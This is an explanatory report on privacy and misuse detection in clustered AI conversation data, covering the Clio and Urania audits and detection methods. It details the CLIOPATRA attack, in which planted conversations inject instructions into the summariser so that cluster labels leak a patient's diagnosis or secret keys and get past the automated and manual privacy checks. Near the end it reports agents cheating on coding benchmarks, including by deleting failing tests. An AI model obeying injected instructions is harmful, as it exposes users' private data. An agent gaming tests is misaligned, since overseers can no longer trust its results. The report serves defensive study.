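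The audit started from finished clusters, so it couldn't test attacks that influence how the clusters form. Anthropic has also updated the threat model since the testers received it, so the published version isn't exactly the one they used.

### CLIOPATRA and planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues tested an attacker who can add conversations. They used a local copy of Clio, built from its published prompts, rather than Anthropic's live system. They gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations and one synthetic medical conversation, which was the target. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and wanted to learn the diagnosis.

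The planted conversations resembled the target closely enough that k-means might put them in the same cluster as the target. They also contained instructions for the models that write the summaries and labels, a technique called *prompt injection*. If the attack worked, the cluster's label would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

A minimum cluster size offers little protection against an attacker who can add conversations to the data. A minimum of 50 should hide each person among at least 49 others, but if the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations, the cluster's label describes only one real user.

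Annamalai and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 targets, with Clio running on four families of models. For comparison, they had a language model guess each diagnosis from the patient's age, sex and symptom, without any clusters, and it was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct diagnoses, strongest attack | Targets answered by the cautious attack | Cautious answers that were correct |
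|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The strongest attack used a language model to read the clusters and always gave an answer, even if it had to guess, so its 39% success rate with Claude includes lucky guesses. The cautious version answered only when a label matched the patient and named a disease. With Claude, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right each time.

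The paper's headline result is that the attack extracts the medical history in up to 65% of cases. That figure appears to come from the cautious attack on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic didn't design Clio's prompts for Qwen, so the Claude figures are a better guide to the risk for Claude users.

The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. In a further test, the attacker knew five symptoms, and the number of clusters rose with the number of conversations to keep the average cluster at 50 conversations. With Claude, the cautious attack succeeded on 26% of targets at 1,000 conversations, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Its answers were always correct, while guesses made without the clusters were right 53% of the time at the largest size. The 2% figure represents two of 100 targets, so the true success rate at that size could plausibly be anywhere from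 0.2% to 7%.

Several features of the copy probably made the attack easier than it would be against Anthropic's own system. The copy enforced a minimum number of conversations but no minimum number of accounts, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could control enough accounts to meet one. Its clusters were small, whereas those in Stanford's part of the 2026 pilot averaged about 1,350 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, the model used in the original Clio, wrote the summaries, and a newer model might resist the planted instructions better.

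### Whether a diagnosis counts as a leak

Claude's summaries of the targets included the patient's sex in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.5% that Tamkin and colleagues reported in their test of Clio. Every target in CLIOPATRA contained medical details, and Annamalai and colleagues counted each detail as a leak. The Clio test used ordinary traffic and counted a summary only if it could identify someone or a particular group.

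A label that reveals a diagnosis to someone who already knows the patient fits one of the examples of a privacy harm in Anthropic's 2026 threat model, "inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition". That example is hard to reconcile with a claim that Clio's summary prompt worked as intended, even though the prompt, which forbids names, locations and other identifying information, doesn't mention diseases.

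In a smaller test, Annamalai and colleagues made up 100 requests to build an app, each containing a secret access key of 24 random characters. With Claude running the copy, the attack recovered 56 of the keys. In the other 44 cases, the key never reached the summary. The imaginary users asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made leaks more likely, as ordinary instructions did in the test by Pham and colleagues.

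### Why the automated check missed every leak

When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack extracted a diagnosis from 163 clusters across the four model families. Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automated check on all 163 clusters. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score for privacy. A second run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than some of the others, did no better.

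This is compatible with the 98% accuracy in Anthropic's test. In that test, someone had added identifying details to the unsafe descriptions. The leaking clusters contained an age, a sex, some symptoms and a disease, each of which applies to many people. According to the model's explanations, the descriptions contained no names or places, and the medical details were generic. This is a reasonable judgement for a reader who knows nothing about the patient.

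The check also receives only the cluster's name and description. The same sentence about an elderly man with a kidney infection could summarise 50 patients, or one patient and 49 planted conversations. Even a better model couldn't tell these cases apart, because the text would be the same in both. The company would have to examine the conversations behind the label, for example by looking for near-duplicates or instructions addressed to the summariser.

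Manual review has the same weakness. Annamalai and colleagues tried a disguised version of the attack whose labels still named the disease but looked harmless, so staff would have little reason to remove them. With Claude, only about 15% of these labels mentioned the patient's age, sex or symptoms, and the attack succeeded on 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

### Quoting, redaction and noise

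Other tests examine how the design of the summaries affects leaks. *CanaryBench* planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then searched the cluster summaries for exact copies. One design summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it, and its summaries included at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

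Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (about 3%) leaked, but nearly every cluster in the same output exposed at least one person's details.

The leaks stopped when the system withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched certain patterns. Some of those patterns were written to match the planted strings, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The test also applied both protections together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Clio's labels don't quote conversations, so the 50 out of 52 result is more useful as a warning to other designers than as an estimate of Clio's leak rate.

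Liu and colleagues tested Urania against their simplified copy of Clio. They generated datasets of 100 conversations and included one sensitive health conversation in half of 200 runs. They then used a simple detector to guess whether the sensitive conversation was present, based on how closely any summary resembled it.

Liu and colleagues scored the detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a run with the sensitive conversation above one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy, but with only 100 runs of each kind, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. They also note that they wrote the conversations casually and that a more careful attack might do better against either system.

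That test used a privacy setting of ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee allows one conversation to make a result about 1.3 billion times as likely. The guarantee therefore provides almost no protection. Any protection in practice came from noise and keyword lists interfering with this particular detector.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their much stronger attack on Urania, using the list of diseases as Urania's keyword list to create a worst case. With Claude models, 48% of the cautious attack's answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the description. The formal guarantees at these values of ε are also very weak, and with Qwen the attack's answers were still all correct at ε = 50.

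Noise therefore seems to protect against planted conversations, but it can also remove much of what a safety team would want to know, as Urania's loss of topics showed.

### A private summary can still hide harms

None of these audits measured whether the clusters revealed misuse. A system that put every conversation under the heading "Help users with various tasks" would pass them all but would not help a safety team find misuse.

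In *CanaryBench*, privacy protections cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32, but the remaining clusters still contained 93% of the planted strings. Because the benchmark placed the strings at random, the missing clusters probably held only about 7% of the conversations. The privacy score would have been just as good if one of those clusters had been about secretly tracking a partner.

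*CanaryBench* measured how tightly the remaining conversations clustered, and the score rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.662. But the score doesn't account for the clusters that had disappeared, so a company could mistake it for evidence that the protections had no downside.

Following the Imperial audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums and remove distinctive wording. Both changes should improve privacy, but here too the audit includes no estimate of how many kinds of misuse they would hide.

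A company could measure both effects at once by extending the planted-case test for rare harms. It would add details of imaginary people to the planted conversations, and a second team would try to identify those people from the output. Repeating the test with different minimums would show how much visibility the company loses for each gain in privacy.

A privacy failure also does not mean that harms are visible. CLIOPATRA got one patient's diagnosis into a label, but only because the attacker surrounded the target with similar conversations and planted instructions to reveal the diagnosis. No one does this for a lone request for help with stalking, so the label of the larger group containing it would normally omit its details.

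### The dispute over whether planting is practical

Anthropic doesn't consider planted conversations a serious risk in its threat model. An attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates or what question the researchers were asking, and random sampling might miss the planted conversations. The conversations would also have to form a cluster above the minimum size and get past automated and human review. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward".

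Random sampling is the strongest part of this argument because a real study would usually leave out the target's conversation, while CLIOPATRA included it in every run. If a study samples one conversation in 100, the target's conversation has a 1% chance of being included, however many conversations the attacker plants. If the attack then works on 2% of included targets, its overall chance of success is one in 5,000.

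The attacker would also need to plant about 100 times as many conversations to get the right number into the sample. Planting even more would make reaching the minimum more likely, but it would also make the labelling model less likely to see the target's summary. If 1,000 planted conversations were clustered with the target's, the model's sample of about 50 summaries would include the target's only 5% of the time.

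The attacker's odds improve if the target often discusses the same subject. If someone with a chronic illness had 50 conversations about it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was in the sample. An attacker could also try again in each new study.

Annamalai and colleagues object that Anthropic has considered the wrong attacker. Its threat model separately considers a person who plants conversations without knowing the study's design and a malicious researcher who can't run queries or see individual conversations. But an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know the research question and plant conversations to match it. Annamalai and colleagues argue that widening access and publishing clusters give such people a motive and the means.

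The dates may not always be hard to guess. Someone who knew that METR's study would span the release of a new Claude model could have worked out roughly when to plant conversations. It is unclear how far in advance anyone outside Anthropic knew the exact dates.

As for the number of conversations, Annamalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's reports of malicious actors using Claude on a large scale. These reports show that some people can operate many accounts, but those people usually get something of value from each conversation, such as spam or resold access. A small chance of learning a stranger's diagnosis is a much weaker incentive, though a stalker or a hostile government might still find it worthwhile to target a particular person.

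Part of the disagreement is about what an audit should assume about the attacker. Annamalai and colleagues think audits are most informative when they give the attacker more power than seems practical today. Anthropic planned its audit around an outsider who works only from published material. In *Research highlight*, the privacy blogger Ted describes an earlier position between the two. Ted was mildly surprised that Clio had no provable guarantee, but thought its layers of protection sounded reasonable and didn't want to criticise it publicly without a demonstrated risk.

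CLIOPATRA shows that the layers can fail together, but not that an attacker could make this happen in Anthropic's real traffic at an acceptable cost. Anthropic's view that the risk is low seems right for a single study and a randomly chosen user. The argument will weaken if the programme grows, because more people will know the study designs in advance and regular studies would make their dates easier to predict.

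When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and described several possible defences, including filtering summaries and labels better and restricting access to the system. Raising the minimum number of users should also help, since an attacker would need more accounts. Anthropic could test these defences in a way the Imperial audit didn't, by letting a red team plant conversations in real traffic and target only imaginary users.

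### Planted conversations that distort a study

An attacker could also plant conversations to mislead researchers. Anthropic's threat model mentions attackers who want to make a topic look larger than it is or create a new cluster. It classes this as a problem of research integrity, not privacy, and again relies on the argument that planting conversations is impractical.

That argument is weaker here because the attacker doesn't need any particular person's conversation to be in the sample. If one in 100 conversations is sampled, an attacker who plants 6,500 has about a 97% chance of getting at least 50 into the study. If those came from enough accounts and were clustered together, they could meet an illustrative minimum of 50 conversations and create a cluster about a form of misuse that hardly anyone engages in.

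Figures for rare harms are even easier to distort. Anthropic's September 2026 election study put violations at the equivalent of about five in 250,000 conversations. At the same sampling rate, 500 planted violations would add an average of five to the sample, doubling the estimate. A competitor could plant them to make Claude look dangerous, or a campaign group could do so to argue for regulation.

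The disguised version of CLIOPATRA worked because planted text influenced what the labelling model wrote. A fraudster could try the same technique to hide a cluster of fraudulent requests under a harmless name. Annamalai and colleagues didn't test this, but it would matter even in a safety run, because staff who can open the conversations may still use the labels to decide which ones to open.

Anthropic has some protection against mass planting. Clio found large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts in several of its 2024 safety investigations. Anthropic could remove such accounts from the data before a research run, although 500 varied conversations would be much harder to spot than 50,000 near-copies. It could also compare each label with measurements that the text can't influence, such as the age of the accounts and how many conversations each one contributed. A cluster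 called "Help with school essays" would deserve a closer look if nearly all of it came from accounts created in the same week.

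## What clustering has found in deployment and what other methods find

No published test measures how many harms clustering misses in real traffic, so some of the best evidence is its record in deployment, nearly all of which comes from Anthropic. The Clio paper describes several cases from 2024 in which clustering led to action against users. Anthropic's 2026 reports describe many more cases, often far more serious, and credit none of them to clustering.

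### Networks of similar accounts

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio exposed groups of accounts. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found a coordinated, automated operation producing search-engine spam.

The second case was a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play requests from many accounts, all using the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Explicit content also breaks its rules, but the company generally doesn't remove an account for one violation. In the third case, a large amount of traffic from several accounts turned out to come from people reselling access to Claude without permission.

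K-means suits these cases because each involves many similar conversations that are harmless or minor when read alone. A reviewer who read one request for keywords would have no reason to act, but several hundred on one topic would look odd. Similarity doesn't prove abuse, though. Three hundred requests for plumbing keywords could come from one spammer or from 300 plumbers, and staff had to investigate the accounts to find out which. A research run couldn't have settled this, because it can't be traced to accounts.

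Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts or conversations each network involved, or how many suspicious clusters were innocent. The cases therefore show that clustering can find such networks, but not how reliably it does so or how much staff time it wastes.

### A product launch and an election

Anthropic also ran Clio at times when it expected unfamiliar misuse. In October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, it used Claude to find conversations involving computer use and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Trust and Safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. The paper doesn't name any unexpected harm found in these runs.

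Clio runs covering the months before the 2024 US elections showed a range of harmless uses, such as explaining the US political system. Anthropic staff examined some clusters further, using more Clio runs and limited manual review, and in some cases removed accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

Anthropic's rules already prohibited campaigning, so Anthropic could presumably have used a classifier to look for it from the start. The election work is therefore weak evidence that clustering reveals misuse nobody predicted. The spam network is better evidence, because checking each conversation separately would have flagged none of them. Anthropic may also have found new harms that it decided not to publish.

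### Checking safety classifiers against clusters

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They clustered 500,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and compared each cluster's average concern score, assigned by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half the variation in the other.

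The disagreements were more useful to the safety team. A cluster with many flags and a low concern score suggests false alarms, and several clusters fitted this description:

- Requests for help with résumés and job applications. These contain a lot of personal information, which the classifiers may have mistaken for an attempt to track someone.
- Programming questions related to security or networking.
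- Combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which list weapons, attacks and damage.

A cluster with a high concern score but few flags suggests that the classifiers missed harm. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may not be failures, because they may have stayed within the rules or Claude may have refused. The comparison also left out some of Anthropic's classifiers.

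The main weakness of this comparison is that its reference standard, the concern score, is itself a model's judgement. The score had agreed well with human scores, and Tamkin and colleagues treated it as correct. But if both models rate a new kind of fraud as harmless, its cluster will have a low score and few flags, and nothing will mark it as a problem.

Comparing averages can also hide errors within a cluster. Suppose the classifiers flag 20 harmless conversations in a cluster of 1,000 and miss 20 harmful ones. The cluster's flag rate would be correct even though the classifiers got 40 conversations wrong. The method works best when the same mistake affects much of a cluster, as with the translations.

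Combining the two tools this way is still sensible, and it fits Anthropic's advice to measure prevalence with classifiers and use clusters for qualitative detail. For example, once clustering has shown that a classifier misses translations, a company can retrain the classifier on them and then track how common they are.

### What revealed the cases in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the numbers below don't measure how common each type of misuse is. The last column lists what first revealed the cases, where Anthropic states it.

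| Type of case | Cases | First signal |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 9 | Outside tips (2), internal detections (2), investigations (5) |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Internal investigations (4), not stated (2) |
| Biology | 5 | A request blocked by a classifier (1), not stated (4) |
| Distillation | 7 laboratories | Account metadata and classifiers in general, not stated for each campaign |
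| Cyber operations | 5 main cases | Not stated |
| Surveillance | 10 | Not stated |
| Scams | 1 | Not stated |

The word "cluster" appears often in this report, but it refers to groups of accounts or activity that investigators have linked, not the output of k-means. Terms such as "internal detections" and "internal investigations" could include leads from Clio, so clustering may have played a part even though Anthropic didn't publicly credit it.

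Other descriptions of this work are equally general. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways of finding misuse. In a study of 832 accounts banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic credits automated safeguards and investigations together. The company doesn't publish how many cases each method found first, which would be the most direct way to compare the methods.

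### Which of these operations could form a cluster

The September cases give some idea of what clustering could have found. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts and a custom program to produce fake political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three longer stories and 15 image prompts. The requests would have been very similar, which makes them easier to cluster, but Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or only about 100 batches. If each batch was one conversation and a clustering run sampled one conversation in 100, the sample would contain about one of them.

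A network of more than 20 dating apps presents the opposite problem. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. Even a 1% sample would contain over 23,000 of those messages, easily enough to form a cluster. However, the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The cluster's label might have been something like "Engage in romantic role-play", which would also fit legitimate apps.

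A small weapons team would be hard to find by the number or subject of its requests. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work over many sessions. Much of it involved open-source autopilot software, control settings and flight simulation. In a large sample, k-means would probably have grouped those conversations with civilian drone projects. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and then banned the accounts. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

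### Distillation campaigns

*Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from using Claude this way. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns in which the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report describes campaigns by seven laboratories. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

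Like the networks that Clio found in 2024, these campaigns involved many accounts and requests that were mostly harmless when read alone. They differed in covering varied subjects, from software engineering to long tasks that require planning. Alibaba's requests shared a fixed instruction to write out Claude's reasoning. A summariser asked to state the user's overall request in two sentences would probably describe the programming task and leave out the instruction. K-means would then scatter the campaign among ordinary programming clusters.

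A facet for whether the user wanted Claude's hidden reasoning would group the requests together. But anyone who knew to look for that could build a classifier for it, as Anthropic did. Anthropic also uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts in proxy networks, which pass on requests from people who aren't allowed to use Claude.

Metadata also helped identify who was responsible. In the February cases, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked another campaign to MiniMax through metadata and technical infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. That campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic also uses "behavioural fingerprinting" to find coordinated activity across many accounts.

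Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this is measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The defences include a two-stage classifier with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, which is faster than a clustering run on a week of stored conversations could work.

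The estimate is impressive, but it doesn't measure the classifier's recall. Some of the improvement comes from product changes that make Claude's reasoning harder to obtain. Anthropic can also presumably count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would leave out any campaign it had missed entirely.

### Targeted classifiers

Classifiers are well suited to detecting distillation partly because it is so common. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and three million of them are attempts to extract reasoning. A classifier that caught them all, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would also flag about 97,000 harmless requests, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. If only one request in a million were harmful, the same classifier would flag 100 real cases and about 100,000 harmless ones, so people or a second system would have to check the flags.

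Checking individual requests can be worthwhile when the harm is severe. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated that one request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Clustering is badly suited to finding such a request, because k-means would almost certainly put it into a broader group about virology. A classifier can also check traffic that the company doesn't store.

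Classifiers miss harms outside their categories, and some of those gaps are deliberate. Two of the five biology cases involved venoms and toxins with both medical and harmful uses, and the classifier barely interfered with either. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting information about known weapons, not to judge the intentions of professional scientists. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow all the beneficial work in such fields and also prevent the harm. It wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

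Clustering wouldn't solve this problem either, since a summary doesn't reveal a scientist's intentions any better than the conversation does. But clustering could show which kinds of research fall near the classifier's limits, which would help a company decide where to set them.

### Account-level signals

Signals such as login location, payment details and shared infrastructure don't depend on what anyone writes. They are well suited to detecting organised abuse that covers many subjects or looks harmless in the text, including distillation, reselling and the dating apps. In one of the biology cases, the account would have looked suspicious whatever it discussed, because it had a randomly generated email address and its operator had logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts also used.

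The number of requests per account helps detect some campaigns but not others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. Xiaomi's sent about 400,000 requests from roughly 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 a day per account, which is well within ordinary use.

Account signals are weaker when a harmful user has a normal account, and they can point to the wrong person when someone has stolen a customer's access key. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. The activity would have appeared under customers with good records, although a sudden change in account use might have revealed it.

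A link between accounts doesn't show that all of them were used for harm. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work, and someone still had to look at the content to identify the one that hadn't.

Starting with accounts and then examining their content can work well. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. The company doesn't explain how it sorted the activity into efforts, but clustering would be a reasonable tool because a small group is much easier to separate in a narrow sample than among millions of unrelated conversations.

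### Summaries of one user's work

Hierarchical summarisation, the per-user reporting system that Sumers and colleagues built to monitor computer use, is suited to detecting harm that emerges only over a series of interactions. In one of the September cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with military uses. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. Clio would probably group them with ordinary business correspondence, but a report on the whole account could connect them to the manager's briefings, which openly discussed getting around European trade controls.

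The September report doesn't attribute any case to this system, so it's unclear how often it succeeds in practice. The system also depends on each account belonging to one person or team. The account with the randomly generated email address was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. A report on that account would have had to cover all of the customers' projects, and could easily have given the application one line or left it out.

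In that situation, grouping messages by subject before summarising them might separate the customers. The system could then write a report on each group, which would combine the main strength of clustering with that of hierarchical summarisation. Anthropic hasn't published a test of this combination.

### Outside tips

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a user in the Central African Republic who was writing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

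The Kenyan case would have been hard to find by clustering. The user asked for batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to advertise retail brands, so the political requests could have ended up in a cluster about social media marketing with an accurate but harmless-sounding label. OpenAI's tip gave a reason to look at this user that the wording of a single request would not have given.

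Tips are well suited to finding harms that leave traces outside the company, such as published propaganda, stolen data or abuse of another company's model. They can also confirm what happened after someone left the chat, which analyzing conversations cannot do. In the radio case, the outside investigators helped Anthropic confirm who was involved.

But tips often come after the harm has begun. The radio station was already broadcasting the material every day. In other influence cases, Anthropic saw the content while people were still preparing it and closed their accounts before they had built an audience. Private projects may leave no outside trace for a long time, so tips are a poor way to find someone designing a weapon or building a surveillance system. Tips also depend on journalists and researchers paying attention to a particular country or group.

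A tip can improve the other methods. After the radio case, Anthropic built automated detections based on how the operation behaved. It did the same after the Kenyan case, so it might catch a similar operation without help from an outside investigator.

### Clustering the transcripts of AI agents

Researchers have also begun to cluster records of what AI agents do, often to find unexpected model behaviour, which can occur even when the user has done nothing wrong. Hodoscope, for example, compares groups of agents and helped reviewers find agents that had cheated on coding benchmarks. *TraceDance* also clustered agent sessions, but its 20 clusters per question are probably too coarse to isolate rare misbehaviour.

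This approach is suited to finding bad behaviour that a model repeats across many tasks, especially behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule against. A classifier needs a description of the behaviour first, and account signals don't help when the fault lies with the model. Unlike Claude's real traffic, benchmark transcripts also contain no users' private conversations, so researchers can read the transcripts behind a strange group of actions and check what happened.

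Comparing groups of sessions reveals a habit only if its frequency differs between them. Suppose an agent deletes failing tests in 0.1% of sessions before an update and 0.5% afterwards. With 20,000 sessions from each period, reviewers would see a clear increase, from about 20 cases to about 100. If the rate was 0.5% in both periods, the comparison would show no change, even though the agent deleted tests in about 100 sessions each time. A dangerous action that happens only once would also be unlikely to stand out.

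The summariser can also hide a problem. In the Hodoscope study, a model mistook one form of cheating for routine investigation. If summaries of cheating and honest work use the same words, they will appear in the same region of the map. Asking the summariser what information the agent relied on, instead of what task it performed, might separate them.

To compare real traffic from before and after a model release, a company would need to cluster the old and new sessions together, using the same questions and the same summariser. If it clustered them separately, the clusters would differ even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed, because they vary from run to run.
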